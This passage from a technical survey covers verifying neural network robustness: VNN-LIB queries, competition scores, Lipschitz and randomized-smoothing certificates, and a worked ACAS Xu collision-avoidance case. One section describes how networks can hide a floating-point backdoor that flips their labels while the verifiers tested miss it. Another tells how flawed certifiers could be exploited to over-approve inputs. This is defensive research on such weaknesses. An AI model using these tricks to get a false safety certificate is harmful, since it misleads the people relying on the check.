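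Checking only one target label doesn't remove the worst case, even with only two labels. The saving over an untargeted check is at most a factor equal to the number of other labels. In practice, a dangerous label that scores far below the predicted one may be much quicker to exclude than the runner-up, but this doesn't follow from the theory.

### The VNN-LIB format

VNN-LIB is the standard format for such queries. In version 1.0, a subset of the language of SMT solvers, the untargeted query for the small network looks like this, with Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 standing for the logits of A, B and C:

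```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.75))
(assert (<= X_0 1.25))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.25))
(assert (<= X_1 0.25))
(assert (or (and (>= Y_1 Y_0)) (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))))
```

Replacing the last line with `(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))` checks only the margin over C. Adding `(assert (>= Y_2 Y_1))` turns this into the query for targeted robustness against C. The network's weights are in a separate file in ONNX format.

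According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so each tool accepted a slightly different language. It also couldn't express properties that apply the same network twice. Designers had to build anything the format lacked into the network itself. In a benchmark for aircraft taxiing, for example, an extra connection copies the network's inputs to its outputs so that the output condition can refer to the inputs.

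VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one query, so it can express two-copy properties directly. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track that year were also available in version 2.0, and four others were available only in that version. Tools handled most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained unrecognised content.

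### Scale and results

The table compares scores from the regular tracks of the last two competitions. The 2025 scores are from Kaulen and colleagues, under strict checking of counterexamples, and the 2026 scores are from Ladner and colleagues. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Winner | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 |
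| Second | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |
| Third | PyRAT, 1,228.4 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |
| Proofs by the winner | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples by the winner | 1,082 | 1,182 |

A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, solved 3,108 of the 3,373 queries, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

The winner therefore solved 94% of the queries, but it might settle a different share of the robustness questions an engineer would ask, because each benchmark's designers choose the network, the set of similar inputs and the time limit. In MetaRoom, the camera turns by about 0.00025 degrees or moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The queries on the network with 138 million parameters range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528. ViT, a benchmark of transformer image classifiers, uses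 networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and lets each pixel change by only 1/255.

SuperSimple, one of the 2026 entrants, runs a standard attack and then tries linear bounds without branching, so its results give an idea of how much branching contributes.

| Benchmark | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
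|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (small image networks) | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Whole regular track | 544 | 1,982 | 1,007 | 1,182 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Its zero proofs on CIFAR-100 exaggerate the difference, because the designers of that benchmark had removed the images that simple linear bounds could verify. The collision avoidance benchmark, whose networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, had no such filter, and the full method still found more than twice as many proofs as SuperSimple there.

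Timeouts remain a serious limit for networks trained to be certifiable. Kaulen proposed a benchmark of six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. The table covers the two CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 2/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Certified correct | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
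| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network was harder to verify, but the figures don't show whether it is less robust. If the property holds in every case that timed out, the wider network is robust and correct on up to 74.61% of images, compared with 72.62% for the other network.

### Wrong answers

Nobody knows the true answer to most of the competition's queries. When tools disagree, the judges accept a claimed violation if the tool provides a valid counterexample. A false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this weakness. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, and SAT ReLU contains 100 logic puzzles with known answers, using an encoding similar to the one in the hardness proof.

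Some entrants give false proofs. SobolBox estimates the range of each output by sampling and optimisation, and it answers "unsatisfiable" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 the judges marked 55 of its answers incorrect.

The number of answers marked incorrect depends on how strictly the judges test a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one computer and not on another. They therefore scored the competition a second time with a tolerance of one millionth. The judges then accepted more counterexamples, and the number of answers marked incorrect across all tools rose from 62 to 495.

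With a tolerance of this kind, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it. In the small network with ε = 0.2, the smallest margin of A over B is exactly 0. If ε is a little smaller, A wins on every similar input, but a judge who applies the tolerance would still accept a counterexample near (0.8, 0.2). Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must meet the input constraints exactly. If its outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

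### Proofs about real numbers and networks on computers

A solver's equations describe a network that computes with real numbers, but a network in use computes with *floating-point numbers*. These have a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With the common 64-bit numbers, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, while computing 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

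Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a property proved for the real-number network can be false for the deployed one, because rounding can change the deployed network's output. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own arithmetic, but only to make sure that their bounds contain the exact real-number output. Those bounds need not contain the output of the deployed network.

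They demonstrated this with networks that have a hidden *backdoor*. One neuron computes a sum like the one above, and the result depends on the precision or the order of addition on the computer where the network runs. Based on that result, the network either behaves normally or gives wrong labels. It classified 98.11% of MNIST test digits correctly when behaving normally and 0.11% when the backdoor was triggered. For one version on a graphics processor, changing the number of images processed at once from one to ten was enough to switch between the two behaviors.

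Szász and colleagues then tested whether eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, detected the backdoor on 100 test images. All of them, including the β-CROWN method behind α,β-CROWN, missed the trigger based on precision. They also all missed a trigger that adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. The sum is 512 in this order, but if 2^53 comes first, rounding removes each of the ones and the result is 0. The verifiers did better on easier triggers. All ten configurations detected one whose possible results fall inside the bounds they already compute, and six missed another.

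The hardest trigger did not activate in any of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. Someone also has to build a network with such a trigger on purpose, so the experiments don't show that certificates for ordinary networks are often wrong. The danger is greatest when the supplier of a network stands to gain from a false certificate and knows how the buyer will run the network. For an honestly trained network, the more likely problem is a margin so small that rounding can reverse it.

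If the deployed computer always adds in the same known order, simple interval bounds that follow this order and the computer's rounding rules are sound for the deployed network too. On graphics processors, the order can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme results over all possible orders is NP-hard. A looser bound valid for every order is easy to compute from the number of terms and their sizes. However, each extra allowance for rounding widens the bounds, so the verifier will fail to certify some robust networks.

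## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and random noise

A complete verifier searches for a counterexample at each new input, and the search can take hours. A bound on how fast a network's logits can change as its input changes often lets us rule out a counterexample without searching. A designer can build such a bound into the network, or create one by adding random noise to copies of the input and taking a vote among the network's predictions.

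### From a rate of change to a certificate

A function f is *Lipschitz* with constant K if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. Moving the input by a distance ε then changes the output by at most Kε. Let K_jt be such a constant for the difference between the logits of j and t. If

f_j(x) − f_t(x) > ε · K_jt,

the logit of j stays above the logit of t throughout the ε-ball around x. When j is the predicted label, this proves the margin condition against t, and so also targeted robustness against t.

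Suppose a network computes logits of 5.0, 4.2 and 1.0 for labels 1, 2 and 3, the difference between any two logits has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and ε is 0.5. Then no difference can change by more than 1 inside the ball.

- Label 1 leads label 3 by 4.0, so the certificate excludes label 3.
- Label 1 leads label 2 by only 0.8, so the certificate doesn't exclude label 2. A counterexample may or may not exist.
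- Labels 1 and 2 lead label 3 by 4.0 and 3.2, so the top-2 set {1, 2} can't change.

Dividing each lead by the constant gives the radius within which the certificate holds. The radius is 0.4 against label 2, 2.0 against label 3, and 1.6 for the top-2 set. One run of the network gives a radius for every target, whereas a solver needs a separate query for each.

Targeted robustness against t needs only some label, not necessarily the predicted one, to stay above t. Suppose the logit of label 1 is much steeper, so that its differences from the other two logits have a Lipschitz constant of 10. Label 1's lead of 4.0 over label 3 is now less than the possible change of 5, so the margin certificate fails. But label 2 still leads label 3 by 3.2, and that lead can change by only 1, so the network can't predict label 3.

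The radius also depends on which Lipschitz constant we use. In the small network we checked by hand, A − C equals h₂ − 0.4, which is 0.6 at x = (1, 0). In the maximum norm, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a constant of 2, so the radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3, the exact limit for the margin condition. The logits A and C also have a constant of 2 each. If we add their constants instead of calculating the constant of A − C directly, we get 4 and a radius of only 0.15, because the sum counts the shared neuron h₁ twice.

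A third option uses one Lipschitz constant L for the whole logit vector, measured in Euclidean length. For a given movement of the vector, the difference between two logits changes most when one rises by a and the other falls by a. The vector then moves by √2 · a and the difference changes by 2a, so every difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 · L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting untargeted certificate as the lead over the runner-up divided by √2 · L.

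### Why a product of layer norms is loose

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so designers use an upper bound. Each layer can increase the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For Euclidean distance, the factor for a linear layer is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the factor for ReLU is 1.

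The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because a layer may not stretch most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

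This error grows with depth. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues obtained a Lipschitz bound above ten million, so a lead of 10 gives a radius of less than a millionth. The true constants of standard networks can also be large. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a ResNet-56 lost a lead of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07.

Leino and colleagues found the product especially loose in the maximum norm, and the small network shows how this can happen. Its first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each can change by 2ε, but not both at once, because the first change requires x₁ and x₂ to move in the same direction and the second requires them to move in opposite directions. The product is calculated as if both changes could happen together, so it gives the logit A a constant of 4 instead of 2. In the Euclidean norm, the same layer stretches every direction by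 exactly √2, and the product gives the correct constant for A, also 2. All the certified accuracies below use the Euclidean norm.

The remedy is to use layers that stretch no direction more than another. An *orthogonal* matrix preserves the length of every vector, so any number of them in sequence has a constant of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers:

- Add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only for an orthogonal matrix W. In practice this brings W close to orthogonal but not all the way.
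- Compute W from unrestricted parameters θ by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ).
- Start from an orthogonal matrix and choose each training step so that it stays orthogonal.

None of this works directly for the attention layers of a standard transformer, whose output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

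### A network with a reject label

Leino and colleagues build the certificate into the network by giving the "no answer" output ⊥ a logit of its own. If j is the predicted label, this logit is

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε · K_ji).

This is the highest rival logit after each rival's logit is raised by the most it could gain on j inside the ball. If f_⊥ exceeds f_j, the network rejects the input. Otherwise it outputs j, and the label is certain not to change within ε of x. In the example, f_⊥ is 4.2 + 1 = 5.2, which is above 5.0, so the network rejects the input. With ε = 0.3, f_⊥ would be 4.8, and the network would output "1".

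Because ⊥ is an ordinary output, standard training can include it. The correct answer is never ⊥, so the training loss falls when the correct label's lead grows or when the Lipschitz constants shrink. After training, the upper bound on the CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz constant was 15.8, and the true constant was at least 11.0.

The constants hold over the whole input space, although a certificate at x needs them only near x. A local constant can be much smaller, but a program has to compute it again for every input. Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that a classifier can certify with local constants, another classifier makes the same predictions on them and certifies them all with a global constant, but training might not find that classifier.

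The method was fast and, for 2021, accurate. At ε = 36/255, the CIFAR-10 network's predictions were correct and certified for 58.4% of test images, and certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. Of two earlier methods with deterministic guarantees, one reached 51.3% and took 5.8 seconds, and the other reached 50.9% and took about 42 minutes.

### Certifying a set of labels

Leino and Fredrikson extended the reject label to relaxed top-K robustness. Their network computes the following quantities, where F^k(x) is the set of labels with the k highest logits:

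m_j^k(x) = f_j(x) − max over i ∉ F^k(x) of (f_i(x) + ε · K_ji)

m^k(x) = min over j ∈ F^k(x) of m_j^k(x)

m(x) = max over k ≤ K of m^k(x)

f_⊥(x) = max over i of f_i(x) − m(x)

The first line is the lead that label j is guaranteed to keep over every label outside the top k. The second line takes the smallest such lead in the set, because the set changes if an outside label overtakes any member. The third line picks the k for which this smallest lead is largest. If m(x) is positive, the network can output a certified set instead of ⊥.

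With the logits 5.0, 4.2 and 1.0 and the same constants, m¹ is 5.0 − 5.2 = −0.2. For k = 2, label 1 keeps a lead of 3.0 over label 3, and label 2 keeps a lead of 2.2, so m² is the smaller lead, 2.2. With K = 1, f_⊥ is 5.2, so the network refuses, as before. With K = 2, f_⊥ is 2.8, so the network certifies {1, 2}.

Affinity robustness changes only the maximum over k, which is restricted to values for which F^k(x) fits inside some affinity set. If {1, 2} is an affinity set, the network still certifies the input. If the affinity sets are {1} and {2, 3}, only k = 1 qualifies, and the network does not certify the input.

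The table gives their 2021 results at ε = 0.141 (36/255). *Verified-robust accuracy* is the share of test images on which the network is both correct and certified. The last column gives accuracy without certification, using the matching definition of "correct".

| Dataset | Certified property | Verified-robust accuracy | Accuracy without certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | untargeted robustness | 74.9% | 86.2% |
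| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 98.7% |
| EuroSAT | affinity sets with highway and river | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | the same, with the two crop labels also grouped | 81.9% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | untargeted robustness | 28.1% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | affinity within superclasses | 32.3% | 52.0% |

These rows measure different properties, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The untargeted rows require the correct label to be the certified one, while the relaxed rows only require it to belong to a certified set of up to three or five labels. As with these networks' rejection rates, part of the rise comes from this weaker requirement. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network's score falls more under certification than the standard one's, by 34.6 percentage points compared with 19.2.

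The superclass network gives further evidence that training for the weaker property also helps. On CIFAR-100, 22% of the images that the relaxed top-5 network certified had certified sets with classes from more than one superclass. If those certificates didn't count, the top-5 network would reject about 66% of all images, compared with 59.9% for the network trained with superclass affinity sets.

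### Constants that are too small

A certificate divides by the Lipschitz constant, so an underestimate makes the radius too large. Leino and colleagues, like many others, compute spectral norms with the *power method*, which repeatedly applies a layer to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. The estimates approach the norm from below. For example, if a layer triples one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, its norm is 3, but the first three estimates starting from (1, 1) are 2.24, 2.86 and 2.98. With a lead of 3, a program that stopped after the first estimate would certify a radius of 1.34 instead of 1.

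Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an attacker could exploit flaws in existing certifiers of this kind. In one demonstration, which Brau and colleagues describe, a certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. For comparison, Leino and colleagues reported a verified-robust accuracy of 62.8% at the same ε.

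Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it meets its specification. *Gram iteration* is another fix. It approaches the norm from above, so stopping early only makes the certificate more conservative.

### Noise and a vote

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier F, whatever its layers, into a *smoothed classifier* G with a known rate of change. G adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input and outputs the label that F is most likely to give the noisy copy. Let p_k(x) be the probability that F gives a noisy copy of x the label k, and let A be the label with the highest probability.

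To get a radius against one target t, we work out how far an attacker must move x before t can tie with A. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

1. Suppose the attacker moves x by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. For a given p_t(x), the probability of t grows most if F gives the label t to everything on the far side of a plane perpendicular to the move, and to nothing on the near side.
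2. In that worst case, p_t starts at Φ(z) for some z and ends at Φ(z + r/σ). So Φ⁻¹(p_t) can rise by at most r/σ.
3. By the same argument in reverse, Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most r/σ.
4. A therefore stays ahead of t as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_t) + r/σ, which gives

r < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)).

Suppose σ is 0.5, A has a probability of 0.70, the runner-up has 0.25 and the target has 0.01. The radius against the runner-up, which is also the untargeted radius, is 0.25 × (0.524 + 0.674) ≈ 0.30. The radius against the target is 0.25 × (0.524 + 2.326) ≈ 0.71.

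Brau and colleagues point out that this is another Lipschitz certificate. The values Φ⁻¹(p_k) serve as logits, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so the difference between any two has a constant of 2/σ. These constants depend only on the noise, so F can be any classifier.

Like other margin certificates, the radius of 0.71 is conservative for the targeted property. At that radius t could become as probable as A, but a third label could be more probable than both. If there are only four labels, t needs a probability of at least 1/4 to win, and it can't reach that until r is 0.5 × (2.326 − 0.674) ≈ 0.83. With ten labels the same argument gives only 0.52, so the formula with p_A is better.

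### What the vote guarantees

The guarantee applies only to G. The original classifier F may still have adversarial examples very close to x, so the certificate doesn't protect anyone who deploys F without the noise.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so a program estimates them from thousands of noisy copies, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Estimating from a finite sample also limits the radius. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least about 0.9993. The usual method then assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival, which gives a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), or about 3.2σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. In the MNIST experiments in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), ordinary smoothing with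 σ = 0.25 certified 69.0% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00.

At 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten certificates in a test set of 10,000 can be wrong on average. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even this rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. That depends on the use, since other parts of the system may fail more than one time in a thousand. A deployed program must also estimate G again at the altered input. Near the edge of the certified ball, two labels can be almost tied, and a finite vote may pick the wrong one even though the certificate for G is correct.

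### Smoothing against chosen labels

The usual assumption about the remaining probability ignores useful information when only some labels matter. In the example, it gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.524 ≈ 0.26 against every label, even the target, whose probability is only 0.01. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead estimate an upper limit on the target's own probability. For a group of forbidden labels, they use the highest of the individual limits. They prove that, when the probabilities are known exactly, the radius against any one label in the group is at least as large as the radius against the whole group, which is at least as large as the untargeted radius.

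Their program splits the allowed error α between its estimates of p_A and p_t, so the new radius is valid with confidence 1 − α. With finite samples the usual radius is sometimes larger, so the program returns the larger of the two. Relying on both radii adds a little to the risk of error, but summing the error probabilities guarantees a confidence of 1 − 1.5α in the returned value.

Xin and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge the radii for the costly confusions. The table covers CIFAR-10 images whose label has at least one costly confusion and shows the share with a certificate against those confusions, with ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.5.

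| Costly confusions | Best network trained for general robustness | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| one label to any other | 27.3% | 54.8% |
| several labels to any other | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| one label to several others | 45.2% | 80.4% |
| one label to one other | 58.0% | 92.4% |

The cost-sensitive networks had an overall accuracy of about 67%, slightly higher than the others. At ε = 0.25, for one label and one target, the method of Zhang and Evans certified 92.4% of the relevant images, with an overall accuracy of 61.2%. Smoothing with cost-sensitive training certified 93.5%, with an overall accuracy of 80.9%, though its certificates are probabilistic.

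The results on photographs of skin lesions were much weaker. Xin and colleagues penalised labelling a malignant lesion "benign" ten times as heavily as the reverse error. Their network was certified on 34.4% of the relevant images, up from 11.8% with ordinary smoothing. But it recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions even without an attack, so most of the images that need a certificate against the label "benign" could not be certified.

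Smoothing can also protect a set of labels. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derived the radius within which a given label stays among the k most probable. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.5, it certified for 62.8% of images that the correct label stays in the top five. Leino and Fredrikson point out that taking the smallest radius over the top k labels gives ordinary top-k robustness, which doesn't depend on the true label.

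### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Larger networks and more training data have improved deterministic certificates considerably since 2021. Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt, a network with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its matrices stay orthogonal throughout training, and it replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some channels of the image by one pixel. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges, only shifts and shifts with a change of sign preserve all distances.

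The table shows verified-robust accuracy in the Euclidean norm. The figures for BRONet, a network from 2025, come from the comparison by Hu and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 networks from 2025 and 2026 both used extra training images from a generative model, as did BRONet on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | No perturbation | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
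| CIFAR-10 | Leino and colleagues, 2021 | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025 | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt trained for larger changes, 2026 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

At ε = 1, the previous best Lipschitz network in their comparison had reached 14.2%. At 36/255, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet is only half a percentage point, although LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, extra data raised the verified-robust accuracy of one LipNeXt network from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds about 5%, so each further gain will require a larger increase in data.

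The certified changes are small. A Euclidean length of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 of a level each. On a 224 × 224 colour image, even ε = 1 allows an average change of about two thirds of a level. For comparison, the noise that Tramèr and colleagues called imperceptible had a length of 19.

Smoothing scales more easily because it can use an existing classifier. Recent systems add noise, remove most of it with a diffusion model and then classify the cleaned image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses a pretrained ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images. Smoothing takes much longer to certify, however. In the 2021 comparison by Leino and colleagues, it reached 64.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 58.4% for their own method, but certifying the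 test set took more than ten hours instead of 0.4 seconds. According to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations of smoothing therefore use at most 1,000 images, which makes small differences from the deterministic results hard to interpret.

### From balls to equivalence classes

Both methods measure a change by its length, so both naturally certify balls. A certificate for a ball also covers an equivalence class if the whole class lies inside the ball, but this rarely helps because equivalent inputs can be very far apart. In the experiment with a 40 × 40 patch in a fixed corner, two equivalent colour images can differ in 4,800 values by up to 1 each, which gives a Euclidean distance of up to about 69. A certificate at ε = 1 covers almost none of that class. Gaussian noise has the same problem, since the noise distributions around two images that far apart hardly overlap.

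The solution is to map equivalent inputs to the same point. Normal forms do this, because every member of [x] has the same normal form N(x). A Lipschitz network or a smoothed classifier can then certify a ball around N(x). The certificate covers the whole equivalence class of every input whose normal form lies in that ball.

Whether a certificate around N(x) also covers small changes to x depends on N. Replacing each pixel with the average of its 2 × 2 block never increases the Euclidean distance between two images, so a certificate of radius ε around N(x) covers the ε-ball around x and every input equivalent to a member of that ball. Sorting a point cloud by first coordinate doesn't have this property, because a small change to x can reorder the points and move the normal form outside most certified balls.

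A designer can also change the distance instead of the input. The Lipschitz argument doesn't need a norm, and Brau and colleagues describe work that applies it to text using a version of *edit distance*, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The certificate then holds for up to a certain number of edits, but closeness in edit distance is still not transitive.

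Suppose we measure distance by counting all edits except changes of capitalisation. Then "free" and "FREE" are at distance 0, and the ball of radius 0 around "free" is exactly its equivalence class. But a function that is Lipschitz for this distance must give equal logits to any two inputs at distance 0. So a network has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it ignores capitalisation, which the designer has to ensure separately, for example by converting every email to lower case.

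## A case worked through: regions of an aircraft collision avoidance network that are safe against chosen labels

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it when Gopinath and colleagues made it the main test of DeepSafe. A targeted property suits it well because some of its possible errors are much more dangerous than others. If an aircraft should turn strongly left, turning weakly left may still avoid the other aircraft, but turning right may cause a collision.

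The system uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The version that Gopinath and colleagues studied uses 45 networks, one for each combination of a previous advisory and a rounded value of the time, so each network has five inputs. They tested one of these networks, which has 300 ReLU neurons in total, although the preprint gives 300 per layer.

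In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score wins. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* multiplies the scores by −1 so that the highest score wins, as is usual for classifiers. The conditions below also use the negated scores.

### Regions from labelled data

DeepSafe groups inputs with known labels and checks the network on the region that each group occupies, rather than on balls of one fixed radius around single inputs. The grouping starts from *k-means*, a standard algorithm that picks k centres at random, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

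Ordinary k-means does not use labels. DeepSafe starts with k equal to the number of labels, then runs k-means again inside each cluster that contains more than one label, until every cluster has a single label. For example, suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the label A and 3, 8, 9 and 10 have the label B. With k = 2, the clusters are {0, 1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10}. The mixed cluster splits into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and {2, 3} then splits into {2} and {3}.

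Each cluster then becomes a ball around its centre. The true label may change near the edge of a cluster, where there are few inputs, so Gopinath and colleagues set the radius r to the average distance from the centre instead of the largest. For example, the cluster {8, 9, 10} has its centre at 9 and an average distance of 2/3, so its region runs from about 8.33 to 9.67 and leaves out the inputs 8 and 10.

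The method relies on the assumption (Hypothesis 1 in the preprint) that every input within r of the centre has the cluster's label as its true label. If this holds, the network is wrong whenever it gives an input in that region a different label.

Shrinking the clusters doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, even for the labelled data. Suppose one cluster contains the inputs −4, 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1, all labelled A, and another contains 1.5 and 3.5, both labelled B. Their centres are 0 and 2.5, every input is nearest to its own centre, and k-means can stop there. The outlier at −4 raises the average distance from the centre of the A cluster to 1.6, so the cluster's region runs from −1.6 to 1.6 and contains 1.5, which is labelled B. A network that labels 1.5 correctly would fail the check.

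Gopinath and colleagues try to avoid such cases by checking only the densest clusters, where density is the number of points divided by r. This measure favours large clusters when there are several dimensions. With five input dimensions, a cluster of 2,000 points with r = 10 counts as twice as dense as a cluster of 100 points with r = 1, but it has 1/5,000 as many points per unit of volume.

If no two regions overlap, "lies in the same region" is an equivalence relation on the inputs they cover. A proof that the network gives one label to a whole region then establishes untargeted robustness at every input in it. If regions overlap, the relation is only a tolerance relation. In both cases it depends on where the labelled data lie, not on which encounters a pilot would regard as alike, so two nearly identical encounters on either side of a region's edge don't count as similar.

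### One query per advisory

For a cluster with centre c, radius r and label l, DeepSafe sends the solver Reluplex a separate query for each other label t. The query asks for an input x with

‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and f_t(x) ≥ f_l(x).

This is the query for the pairwise margin condition. If it is unsatisfiable, the network labels no input in the region as t. If it has a solution, the network may still give that input a label other than t, as the preprint notes.

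With five advisories, each cluster needs four queries. DeepSafe starts with the label that scores second highest at the centre because that label is the most likely to produce a counterexample, and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists.

If all four queries are unsatisfiable, the network gives the cluster's label to every input the queries cover. Gopinath and colleagues also conclude that Hypothesis 1 then holds, but that doesn't follow, because the hypothesis is about true labels and the queries test only the network. They acknowledge elsewhere in the preprint that the network's label and the cluster's label can be the same and still be wrong if the data are unrepresentative.

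The queries also cover less than the region. For ACAS Xu, DeepSafe forms clusters by Euclidean distance, which Reluplex can't encode, so the query uses the *Manhattan distance*, written ‖·‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. The preprint justifies the switch by stating that the Manhattan distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance. In fact, it is never smaller. For example, a change of (3, 4) has a Euclidean length of 5 and a Manhattan length of 7. The preprint's conclusion is still correct, because every input within Manhattan distance r of the centre is also within Euclidean distance r, so the search stays inside the region.

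Gopinath and colleagues say that a proof then holds only for the part of the cluster that the solver checked. In five dimensions, the queries cover about 5% of the region, because the Manhattan ball of radius r has a volume of 2⁵r⁵/5! ≈ 0.27r⁵ and the Euclidean ball has a volume of about 5.26r⁵. The largest cube that fits inside the Euclidean ball would cover 11%.

Shrinking the ball reduces the coverage further. If a cluster's inputs were spread evenly through a five-dimensional ball, their average distance from the centre would be 5/6 of the largest distance, and the shrunken ball would have 40% of the original volume. The queries would then cover about 2% of the original ball.

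### Results for the 40 densest clusters

The network came with 2,662,704 labelled inputs. DeepSafe divided them into 7,100 clusters with more than one input, averaging 375 inputs each, and 146 clusters with a single input. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against all four other advisories | 18 |
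| Proved safe against some, with timeouts on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out without settling any advisory | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 4 |

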